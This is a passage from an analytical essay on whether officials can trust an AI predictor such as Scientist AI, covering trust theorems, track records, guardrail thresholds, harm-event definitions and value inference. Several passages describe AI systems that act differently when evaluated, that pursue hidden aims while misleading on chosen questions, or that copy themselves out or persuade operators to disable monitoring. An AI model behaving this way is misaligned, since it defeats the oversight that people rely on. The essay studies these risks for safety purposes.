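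X is any quantity that depends on how the world turns out, such as the number of patients without a bed or the benefit of a plan, and E_P(X) is the expert's estimate of it. Total trust requires that when the person learns that this estimate is at least *t*, their own estimate is at least *t* too. Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if they value the expert, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and each decision has finitely many options.

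One half of the proof shows that officials who value the predictor must totally trust it. Suppose total trust fails because the officials would estimate a plan's benefit at only 6 after learning that the predictor puts it at 10 or more. If the predictor chooses between the plan and a certain benefit just below 10, it will pick the plan in exactly the cases where the officials expect the plan to yield 6. They would expect to do better by taking the certain benefit every time, so they don't value the predictor.

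The predictor that gives a severe winter a probability of 0.9 or 0.2 passes the test for officials who consider severe and mild winters equally likely. Suppose an October start does 40 units of harm in any winter, because clinics close, while a December start does 100 in a severe winter and none in a mild one. The expected harm of a December start is 90 under a forecast of 0.9, which makes October the better choice, and 20 under a forecast of 0.2, which makes December better.

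| Policy | Cost if severe | Cost if mild | Expected cost for the officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always October | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always December | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Let the predictor's probabilities choose | 40 | 0 | 20 |

In this choice between two dates, deferring to the predictor can't make the officials worse off, whatever October costs. If October cost 10, the predictor would favour October after either answer, and if October cost 95, the predictor would favour December. In both cases, the officials would make the same choice without the predictor.

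Trust also depends on a person's own starting opinion, so two officials can agree on exactly how a predictor behaves while only one of them has reason to let it decide. An official who gives a severe winter a probability of only 0.05 would consider both of the predictor's possible answers too high. If October costs 10, he would expect December to cost 5, but the predictor would always choose October, so he can't totally trust it. Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust requires a person's opinions to be a weighted average of the opinions the expert might turn out to have.

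Trusting the predictor on each statement separately is not enough either. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible worlds, to which a person gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The person trusts the expert's probability for every statement, and every conditional probability too. An option pays 29 in the first world, but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert would favour the option under any set of probabilities it might have, but the person expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. A ministry might therefore trust all of the predictor's yes-or-no forecasts and still have reason not to let it choose among plans whose value depends on several outcomes.

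In practice, most trust covers some questions and not others, and a person who trusts in this limited way may defer to an expert with a known flaw. A case from Dorst and colleagues can be adapted to four equally likely winters. In one, the predictor gives a severe winter a probability of 1, and the winter is severe. In another it gives 0, and the winter is mild. In the other two it gives 0.6, but only one of them is severe, so it should give 0.5. Suppose starting in October costs 55 and the costs of starting in December are the same as before. Without the predictor, the officials would start in December, at an expected cost of 50. If they follow the predictor, they start in October in three winters out of four, at an average cost of 41.25. If they correct its 0.6 to 0.5, they start in October in only one winter, and the average cost falls to 38.75.

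Valuing an expert therefore means preferring to hand over the decision rather than make it without the expert. Hearing the forecast and then using one's own judgment may be better than either. The equivalence theorem is also about trust on all questions at once. For a single question, Dorst and colleagues only conjecture that total trust is enough to make handing over the decision worthwhile.

All these results take as given the person's utilities and options, which people have to supply. Total trust in the predictor's probabilities doesn't make either of them right. Formally, an option assigns each possible world a number, which is what the outcome is worth to the person who defers. Suppose the officials entered a loss of 40 for an October start, but closing the clinics would be a loss of 120 by their own standards. If they followed the predictor that gives 0.9 or 0.2, their average loss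 would then be 60, more than the 50 for always choosing December, although the predictor's probabilities are as good as before. Following it also couldn't lead them to choose November if nobody had listed that option.

### What a clean record can prove

The officials still need grounds for total trust, and the obvious place to look is a record of accurate forecasts. Dorst and colleagues show that a person totally trusts an expert about some quantity exactly when they expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the expert to do better on one measure is not enough. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. In one case from the paper, a person expects the expert to have the better Brier score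 on every statement. Yet when this person learns that the expert is at least 90 percent confident of a certain statement, they should be only 80 percent confident of it themselves.

Even a perfect record proves little about rare events. Count a failure whenever the predictor gives more than 99 percent to a statement that turns out false, and suppose that each confident answer fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

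(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 answers without a failure, the officials can put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent.

An upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate may be good enough for sending ambulances. But if the ministry relies on 10,000 such answers a year, that rate allows 30 failures, and one of them could let an epidemic through. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the officials would need three million answers without a failure, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 a year. A clean record of 1,000 answers also does little to distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. The chance of such a record is 90 percent at the first rate and 99.9 percent at the second. An official who thought the two rates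 equally likely would lower his probability for the higher one only from 50 to about 48 percent.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from ten winters, and a mistake about the influenza strain would make every answer for that winter wrong. The officials then have only ten independent trials, and the exact upper bound rises to 26 percent. The record also covers only questions that resolve within a few months and, for forecasts that depend on a decision, only the choice the ministry made.

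If developers chose among versions of the predictor by their track records in use, they would also bring back the selection by results that consequence-invariant training excludes. Tests on past events avoid this problem because today's answers can't have influenced those events. Bengio and colleagues permit selection by measures that developers compute from the fixed dataset. But the past also contains few catastrophes to test against.

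Tests may also miss a failure if the system behaves differently during them. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. A system with a hidden aim could answer 1,000 ordinary questions well and mislead the officials only on the one that served its aim. No record of ordinary answers can rule this out, so the officials would also need to know something about how the developers built the predictor.

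### What the construction supports

The safety theorem for Scientist AI offers grounds of that kind. It caps the probability of a dangerous predictor at C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest initial share of dangerous predictors in any band of training scores, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose training ends in one band of scores with probability 0.9 and in another with probability 0.1. The initial shares of dangerous predictors in these bands are 1 and 3 in a million, and training multiplies each share by at most 100. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 120 in a million. The theorem uses the higher share for both bands, so its bound is 300 in a million. If training could multiply the shares by a million, the theorem's bound would be 3, which rules out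 nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

Even if dangerous predictors are rare before training, that is not enough to ensure safety. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) estimates the chance of winning at the board game Go by random play. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, the chance is 10^−200. Yet developers have trained programs that win at Go, because training rewarded winning. The argument for safety therefore depends heavily on C_bad. Even without an explicit signal toward harm, training may favour some feature, such as a certain pattern of errors, that happens to correlate with danger.

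Bengio and colleagues try to make the rarity argument more exact by picturing a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. In the simplest case all directions are equally likely. Let *d* be the number of dimensions, *m* the number that matter for harm, and *v* the share of the total squared error that must fall in those *m* dimensions before the predictor is dangerous. If *v* is larger than the average share *m/d*, the chance of a dangerous direction is at most

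exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)).

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant and a required share of one tenth, the chance is below 10^−31. With 80 relevant dimensions and the other values unchanged, the formula gives 0.28. The first figure is so low because harm requires far more than the average share of error to fall in the relevant dimensions. The formula also assumes that errors spread evenly, which training may not ensure.

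Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test whether training accidentally favours dangerous predictors. Experimenters could define a stand-in for danger, collect predictors with similar scores, and see whether features that training responds to, such as the size of its corrections, predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, that would suggest training could raise the share of dangerous predictors. The initial share is harder to measure. Experimenters can't draw networks at random and count the dangerous ones among those that score well, because a randomly initialised network is almost never accurate.

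The table separates what Bengio and colleagues prove from what they argue or assume.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if training multiplies the share in each band by no more than a fixed factor |
| The exact posterior favours no future over an equally probable counterpart | Proved within their model |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Argued from the coordination that serious harm would need |
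| Training multiplies their share only a little | Argued from the lack of a direct signal toward harm |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Assumed, and to be checked for each deployment |
| The trained predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all queries in use | Assumed for sufficient training |

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the predictor keeps approaching the posterior, and the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This argument does not rely on C_bad, but the ministry would be using a predictor that has not reached the limit. The predictor must also be accurate on the queries that bear on harm, which may be a tiny fraction of all queries.

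The accuracy results have a related restriction, since they cover only the queries people actually make. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident where the posterior is not. At a tolerance of 0.02, for example, the predictor fails if it gives a statement less than 1 percent when the posterior gives it more than 2 percent, or more than 99 percent when the posterior gives it less than 98. They prove that the share of such failures among those queries shrinks toward zero with further training. The proof is short because it assumes that large gaps between predictor and posterior become rare on those queries, and every failure involves such a gap.

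The guarantee covers typical queries, so the predictor can still fail on individual ones. Suppose the share of failures has fallen to one in 10,000, and one query in 20,000 concerns a power cut during an epidemic. The predictor could be overconfident on every such query and still meet the standard. The guarantee also applies to the mix of queries for which developers established it, and an official who starts asking unusual questions changes that mix. Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins for critical uses and require training to give safety-related queries a minimum weight. The minimum weight makes systematic neglect of these queries less likely, but it doesn't guarantee any single answer.

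### Reasons that people can check

The officials might feel more secure if the predictor explained why a shortage is likely, but the explanation would help only if it reflected the information behind the forecast. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this problem, which researchers call ELK. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal model of the room may register the theft, although the image looks normal to the people.

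Developers could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases in which they know the truth. The system could fit all of those cases either by reporting what its internal model contains or by reporting what a person would believe after looking at the image. These answers differ only when the person is mistaken, and in those cases the developers have no correct answers to train on. Hospitals might exaggerate their free beds to the ministry to protect their funding. A predictor could use signs of the exaggeration to forecast ambulance delays accurately, yet still repeat the official count when someone asks about free beds.

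The Scientist AI design separates these two kinds of answer by recording "the hospital reported 40 free beds" in its training data as a communication act. The officials can therefore ask whether 40 beds are in fact free, rather than what someone would report. In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that this yields a one-sided guarantee for a predictor that labels statements true, false or unknown, according to whether their probability is near 1, near 0 or in between. Given enough data and computing power, its confident answers can be trusted, and the worst outcome is that it returns "unknown" for a statement it could have classified as true or false. He accepted that this does not solve ELK, but considered it enough for safety, because people can refrain from acting when the answer is "unknown". The ministry doesn't have that option, because it must pick a date either way.

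Forecasts rarely come near 0 or 1, so Bengio extends the argument by changing the question. Whether the hospitals will run out of beds is uncertain, but the prior and the data already determine whether the posterior probability of a shortage lies between 0.10 and 0.15. A predictor with enough computing power could therefore be confident of the answer to the second question. The 2026 paper takes the same approach but is more cautious, allowing for overconfident answers to rare queries.

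The paper also describes how people could use the Explainer's statements to check a forecast. Suppose the Explainer proposes "a new influenza strain is spreading" as relevant to a bed shortage. The predictor gives the strain a probability of 0.2, and gives a shortage a probability of 0.5 with the strain and 0.1 without it. Together, these figures imply that the probability of a shortage is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the predictor had answered 0.05 when asked directly, anyone could see that the explanation didn't support the answer. The training objective penalises such mismatches, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this discourages plausible explanations that play no part in the forecast.

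An official can use this explanation without retracing the whole calculation. She may know nothing about forecasting hospital beds but have last week's laboratory results, which bear directly on the 0.2. But coherent figures can still be wrong. If the predictor had given the strain a probability of only 0.02, the same sum would come to about 0.11, and the figures would be just as coherent. She would notice the error only if she knew about the strain, and she depends on the Explainer to mention it.

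When an audience member asked what might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the statements' meanings would drift during training. For example, "a bed is free" might come to mean "the hospital lists the bed as free", while the predictor's answers remained coherent. He suggested tests that compare how the predictor and ordinary language models use statements. These tests should work well for statements that people already understand and have often written about, but less well where the predictor draws distinctions that nobody has yet put into words.

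Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may also hold information it can't express in words, and that a hidden process inside it might distort the answers that matter for safety while still giving coherent explanations. They reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to distort many harm estimates in a coordinated way, and that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does the latter. The case for trusting the explanations therefore depends on the same claims about R_shell and C_bad as the safety theorem.

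## How people's values enter through questions, harm definitions and thresholds

Even a trustworthy forecast doesn't settle what officials should do. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.3 that a city's hospitals will run out of beds next month. The ministry could open a reserve ward, but the nurses would have to come from village clinics. To choose, officials must also judge how bad it would be to run out of beds and how bad it would be to move the nurses unnecessarily.

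### From a probability to a decision

The ministry can go wrong in two ways. It can open the ward and not need it, at a cost of F for the false alarm, or it can leave the ward closed when the beds run out, at a cost of M for the miss. Both costs compare the mistake with what the right choice would have cost. If the probability of a shortage is *p*, opening the ward has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, and leaving it closed has an expected cost of *p* × M. Opening is therefore better when

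(1 − *p*) × F < *p* × M, that is, when *p* > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the two costs. Hospital data can help estimate the consequences of each mistake, but people have to decide how much those consequences matter.

Suppose one official thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so she opens the ward at a forecast of 0.3. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, her expected loss is 0.7 from opening the ward and 1.2 from leaving it closed. A colleague accepts the same forecast but thinks both mistakes are equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5 and he leaves the ward closed. New data could end the dispute by moving the forecast above 0.5 or below 0.2, without changing either official's values.

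The relative weight of the two errors can also be calculated from the threshold. Anyone who acts at a threshold *t* behaves as if a miss were (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm. If the ministry opens wards at 0.2 in the capital and at 0.5 in the provinces, it is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm in the capital and equally bad in the provinces, even if nobody decided that it should.

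A formula for choosing a threshold can hide a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that screen text for language models, gives two thresholds for each classifier. One maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful cases caught) and specificity (the share of harmless cases let through). The relative weight this gives to misses and false alarms depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test data. With 500 of each, one miss counts as much as one false alarm. With 10 harmful and 990 harmless cases, one miss counts 99 times as much, because it lowers sensitivity by 1/10 while one false alarm lowers specificity by only 1/990.

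The paper's other threshold is set at the lowest score of any known harmful case, so the classifier catches all of them. A single harmful example with a very low score can therefore make it block many harmless texts. This guarantee covers only the harmful cases the developers already have.

### What people ask

The officials' values affect the result before anyone sets a threshold, because the officials choose what to ask. Suppose the predictor gives the following invented forecasts for the two starting dates of the vaccination campaign, with 12 years of life lost per influenza death and 5 per death from postponed care.

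| Forecast | October start | December start |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from influenza | 400 | 450 |
| Deaths from care postponed at closed clinics | 80 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 480 | 460 |
| Years of life lost | 5,200 | 5,450 |

An official who asks about influenza deaths or years of life lost will choose October, while one who asks about total deaths will choose December. All three forecasts may be accurate. The choice among them depends on whether the ministry is responsible for the deaths its own campaign causes, and on whether a younger patient's death is worse than an older one's.

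The predictor won't broaden a question that is too narrow. If an official asks about influenza deaths, the Explainer is unlikely to mention postponed operations. Whoever drafts the minister's questions can therefore steer the minister, much as the helper in MIRI's toddler example could steer the child by choosing which questions to ask.

### The guardrail's threshold

People also have to decide what the guardrail will let through. They choose a harm event, written H, and a threshold α for each answer. Before the scaffold releases an answer *q*, the predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once on the assumption that the scaffold releases *q* and once on the assumption that it withholds *q*. Bengio and colleagues compare the two in log-odds, where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

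Δ = logit Q(H | *c*, release *q*) − logit Q(H | *c*, withhold *q*)

If the difference is negative, Δ counts as zero. The scaffold releases the answer if Δ is below α and withholds it otherwise. The context *c* includes the query's context and may include earlier queries. Both estimates concern what releasing or withholding the answer would cause. This matters because the ministry may ask more questions in bad winters, in which case released answers would be associated with trouble they did not cause.

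Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.002. The log-odds would rise by about 0.69, from about −6.91 to −6.21. The scaffold withholds the answer if α is 0.5 and releases it if α is 1.0. The predictor gives the same estimates in both cases. One answer can multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.6 with a threshold of 0.5, and by up to about 2.7 with a threshold of 1.0.

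The use of log-odds is itself a choice with moral consequences. The table shows what a rise of 0.5 means at different starting points.

| Probability of H if the answer is withheld | Probability after a rise of 0.5 in log-odds | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The guardrail treats all four increases as equal. The increase in the last row is about 190 times as bad as the one in the first by the expected-cost reasoning used for the reserve ward. A log-odds rule allows smaller increases in probability for rare disasters than for harms that are already likely. This suits the catastrophes the design is meant to prevent, but a ministry worried about a common harm would need a much lower α.

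The rule also has no term for the benefit of an answer. The same α applies to a forecast that could save a thousand patients and to one that satisfies an official's curiosity. Whoever sets α has to weigh the harm against the value of a typical answer, so α will be too strict for some answers and too lax for others.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a more conservative threshold when the predictor can give only a range for the probability of harm. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the estimate is 0.8 percent, with a range from 0.3 to 2 percent. An official would release the answer if they used the estimate, but withhold it if they used the top of the range.

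*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a bound on risk from the most worrying theory instead of an average over theories. Every candidate theory of the world has a posterior probability and an estimate of harm. The bound is the largest product of these two numbers, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory is among the candidates, the true risk stays within this bound at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. If the largest product is 0.00001 and the true theory's prior probability is 0.1, the bound is 0.002 when δ is 0.05 and 0.1 when δ is 0.001. Someone has to choose δ and guess the prior probability of the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

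### Silence as the default

The guardrail compares every answer with giving no answer, so it counts the harm an answer would add but can't make the system give an answer that would prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues note that a withheld answer can trigger a fallback policy, and that a system that acts needs a conservative default action. People have to choose this default too. If the ministry's fallback is to repeat last year's plan, any guardrail that withholds forecasts will favour that plan and whoever benefited from it.

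### The limit on total harm

A separate threshold, A_safe, limits how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of H compared with constant silence. It is necessary because small rises can accumulate. Suppose the probability of H starts at 0.001 and each of 100 released answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Each answer passes if α is 0.5. But if the rises add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the probability to about 0.96.

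The guardrail may not detect this, because each comparison uses the current situation as its baseline. After 50 of these answers, the probability has risen to about 0.13, and the scaffold compares the next answer with 0.13 rather than the original 0.001.

The rises need not add up in this way. A forecast that repeats an earlier one may add nothing, but two answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, like two halves of a recipe for a poison. The guardrail can catch the second half only if the context *c* includes the first, and Bengio and colleagues make the history of earlier queries an optional part of *c*.

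They therefore add a separate condition for the whole series of answers, which is that the total rise must not exceed A_safe when the guardrail uses the exact posterior. They stress that this does not follow from the rule for single answers, and that somebody has to check or assume it for each harm event and deployment. One option is a fixed limit per answer. If A_safe is 0.69, which allows the odds to double, and the ministry expects to ask 100 questions, each answer may add only 0.0069. Another option is to keep a running total and stop at the limit. If each answer adds 0.1, the first six add 0.6 and the seventh would exceed the limit. The scaffold would then have to withhold every further answer that adds as much, so a hospital that asks in January would be refused an answer it could have had in September.

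Bengio and colleagues call A_safe a normative threshold that the designer fixes. A stricter value makes their safety theorem harder to satisfy, because more predictors then count as dangerous. Suppose that in one band of training scores, one predictor in a billion would raise the log-odds of H by more than 1.0, while 50 in a billion would raise them by more than 0.1. Lowering A_safe from 1.0 to 0.1 increases the share of dangerous predictors in that band fiftyfold, although the predictors themselves have not changed. The theorem therefore gives weaker assurance that the stricter standard will be met. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off but do not say where to set the threshold.

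### Choosing the harm event

The thresholds limit the probability of H, so they protect people only from what H covers. Bengio and colleagues give several examples of harm events. In one, the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server or persuading operators to turn off monitoring. In another, it has concentrated economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Somebody has to decide which reductions in human control are "meaningful" and how much concentration is too much.

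Small changes in H can reverse the guardrail's decision. Suppose the scaffold is about to release a forecast that would lead the ministry to start vaccinating in October and close some clinics. If the scaffold withholds the forecast, the ministry will start in December. The table checks this forecast against four possible harm events, using invented probabilities and an α of 0.5.

| Harm event | Probability if withheld | Probability if released | Rise in log-odds | Result |
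|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry can no longer shut the system down | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | Release |
| More than 50 patients die because clinics closed | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| More than 50 patients die because clinics closed or beds ran out | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0 | Release |
| At least one person dies of influenza | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0 | Release |

The guardrail withholds the forecast to protect the clinics' patients, but releases it once H also includes patients who die for lack of beds. The combined event gives both kinds of death equal weight. Because H is either true or false, 51 deaths count the same as 5,000, and 50 deaths don't count at all.

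The last row shows that a very broad harm event can disable the guardrail. Someone will almost certainly die of influenza whatever the ministry does, so no answer can raise the probability much further. An event that no answer can affect also disables the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is then vacuous, since no predictor counts as dangerous. Their theorem gives the best possible bound, zero, even though such a definition of harm protects nobody.

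The argument that dangerous predictors are rare covers only harms that take many coordinated errors. But a single wrong figure for a vaccine dose could kill patients. A ministry might want H to cover both kinds of harm, but the theorem offers much less assurance against harm from a single error.

People write H in ordinary language, so they don't have to define every term, and the predictor can give weight to several readings. Suppose H is "patients suffer because clinics closed". If only physical harm counts as suffering, releasing an answer leaves the probability of H at 0.001. If distress counts too, releasing it raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.02. If the predictor gives this broader reading a weight of 0.1, the average probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0029, or by about 1.07 in log-odds, and the scaffold withholds the answer even at a threshold of 1.0. *Superintelligent Agents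 Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this as a safety advantage, because one sufficiently plausible reading can be enough to block an action.

If the broad reading has a weight of only 0.01, the rise is about 0.17 and the answer passes. These weights come from how people have used the words in the training data, so if the officials never decided whether distress counts, that depends largely on common usage.

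Bengio and colleagues admit that they don't know how to choose the right harm event, H. They call this choice a "very difficult normative question" and add that an H that left no loophole, even for a system that searched hard for one, would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, because people could tell a powerful agent to avoid H and let it work freely. The earlier paper explains that such an H is out of reach because nobody knows how to write a computer function that perfectly separates right from wrong.

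They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect here, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. The predictor has no goal that would lead it to look for gaps in H, which is an advantage over an agent that has to pursue its goal while avoiding H.

Suppose officials consider 10,000 plans, of which 100 would do serious harm, and H covers 95 of those 100. If the guardrail blocks only those 95, 5 harmful plans remain among 9,905. The chance that a randomly picked plan is harmful falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. But the lower figure assumes that the choice of plan is unrelated to the gap in H, and a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan may favour the harmful plans that H fails to cover.

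H also influences training more than the reply suggests, because it determines which queries receive the minimum weight for safety. If the ministry rewrites H a year later, the guardrail will have to answer queries that may have had little weight in training. Its estimates of the new harm could be poor even if its estimates of the old harm were excellent.

### Asking the predictor for values

The design gives the officials little basis for avoiding these choices by asking the predictor what is right. It records moral claims, like most other claims, as communication acts, such as "someone said that torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues say that even if moral claims can be true, the predictor, like human scientists, has no guarantee of reaching the moral truth. They restrict their accuracy guarantees to claims that are determinately true or false.

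Suppose the predictor gave a probability of 0.8 to the statement that closing a village's only clinic is wrong. People can check its 0.8 forecasts of rain by counting whether rain follows about eight times in ten, but they can't count how often moral claims rated at 0.8 turn out to be true. Nor can measurements show which sources are reliable about right and wrong, as they help to do for vaccines. The probability given to the moral claim would therefore depend heavily on the predictor's prior and on what people happen to have written.

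Questions about what people value are more promising. The officials could ask the predictor what share of the villagers would accept the closure if a bus took them to the city twice a week, and they could check the answer with a survey. But if the predictor estimates that 70 percent would accept it, the officials still need a reason to let the majority decide, and the forecast doesn't provide one.

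People may also answer a survey badly because they are misinformed or haven't thought about the issue. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an ideal called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as what they would want agreed. The ministry could ask a predictor a modest version of this question, such as whether the villagers would endorse the closure after a month of study and discussion.

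To ask that question, the officials would have to specify what the villagers study, who speaks to them and in what order. Order matters because even the sequence of questions in a survey can change the values people report. If the villagers would approve after hearing the city's doctors first but object after hearing their own nurse first, the predictor can forecast both results correctly, and the officials would still have to decide which discussion counts. They also couldn't check the forecast against a real result, as they could with a survey, because the month of discussion is hypothetical.

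Christiano's *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012) tries to make this kind of ideal precise. It defines what is valuable as the output of a hypothetical process in which a person with enormous computing power thinks for as long as they like, then writes down their conclusions. Nobody has to run the process, because an AI system can reason about what it would produce. This suits a predictor better than a direct moral question does, because if the definition is mathematically exact, its output is a determinate fact, like a distant digit of π. But somebody must still choose the person and decide to accept the conclusions. A person who thought in isolation for a thousand years might reach views they would now find appalling.

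Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing what people do, instead of asking them hypothetical questions, isn't enough to infer their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

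Suppose an official always starts the vaccination campaign in October. She may want to protect patients and be good at doing so. She may have no preferences and act from habit. Or she may want as many people as possible to fall ill, but always mistakenly choose what prevents the most illness. All three explanations fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given some way of turning those preferences into actions. More observation doesn't help, because their result holds even if the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

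Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The one without preferences needs almost nothing more, because it lists the behaviour and sets every reward to zero. A sensible explanation must also describe the person's biases, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any explanation produces another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

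This affects Scientist AI directly, because its prior favours causal models with short descriptions. Suppose the explanation without preferences needs 100 bits beyond the behaviour itself and the sensible one needs 1,000. If each bit halves the prior probability, the prior favours the explanation without preferences by a factor of 2^900. Observed behaviour can't reverse this, because both explanations predict it equally well, and both give the same forecast of what the official will do next. A predictor could therefore forecast people's behaviour extremely well while attributing to them no preferences, or the opposite of their real ones.

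The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. Their model also leaves out brain scans, which a predictor could learn from. Scans might show that one process in the brain sets targets and another carries them out, which would count against the habit theory. But to treat those targets as the person's real preferences and failures to meet them as errors, the observer would still need a view about what counts as an error.

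Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. A predictor could learn to forecast those judgments, and could then give an official a useful answer about whether most people would call a certain choice a mistake. If she relied on that answer, she would be adopting the majority's idea of a mistake.

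People judge the same behaviour and choices differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gamble, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The officials would therefore have to choose whose judgments to forecast.

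### Whose values count

Several groups have a claim to a say in the questions, harm definitions and thresholds. In the Scientist AI design, the designer specifies H and A_safe, and the user sets the threshold for single answers. The organisation that runs the system also chooses the questions. The results affect the public, but the design gives it no direct part in these choices.

The designer, the ministry and the villagers have different interests, even if they are all honest. The designer has a reason to prefer strict limits, because they will be blamed if the system helps to cause a scandal, while few people will notice if the limits block a useful answer. The ministry has a reason to want more answers, because it will be criticized if the beds run out. Villagers who lose their nurses may care little about the reputation of either the designer or the ministry.

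The reserve ward example shows how much the result depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose there are nine city residents for every villager, with the following costs per person:

| Whose costs count | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Villagers | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Both groups, with equal weight per group | 2 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
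| Both groups, with equal weight per person | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.24 |

At a forecast of 0.3, the ministry opens the ward if every person has equal weight and leaves it closed if each group has equal weight, though both rules sound fair. The table also assumes that harms to a villager and to a city resident can be compared on one scale, which no forecast can establish. Coherent extrapolated volition offers little help here because it relies on wishes that agree, and the two groups might still disagree after further thought. The ministry can sometimes reduce the conflict by changing the options. For example, paying for a mobile clinic would reduce the harm a false alarm does to the villagers, and so lower their threshold.

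The scaffold's criteria must be explicit and audited, so villagers could see that a rule had left out their clinic, as long as someone published the rule. But an explicit rule can still be unfair, and the requirement doesn't settle who appoints the auditors or whether the people affected can appeal.

Control over H matters most when the harm event restricts the organisation that uses the system. One example above is a concentration of political resources in a single actor, and that actor could be the government that runs the predictor. A government that can edit H without anyone else's agreement could remove this protection. If only the designer can edit H, a private organisation, possibly in another country, decides which risks the public has to accept. Requiring both to agree would stop either from weakening H alone, but it would also let either block an improvement. The original wording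 would then be hard to change, even after the public found a harm it left out.

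## What happens when people search for plans the predictor rates well

Suppose a planner at the ministry writes a program that combines starting dates, clinic sites and age groups into 1,000 vaccination plans. The program uses the predictor to estimate how many hospital admissions each plan would prevent, then sends the minister the plan with the highest estimate.

The predictor and this program optimize together even though neither has a goal, like the chess classifier and the code that plays its highest-scoring move. Anything that raises a plan's score, including a mistake by the predictor, helps the plan reach the minister.

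### Four ways the search can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a measure of it, and who keeps the options that score above a threshold. In the ministry's search, the measure is the predictor's score and the goal is whatever the officials want from a plan. The four forms of Goodhart's law differ in why the measure diverges from the goal.

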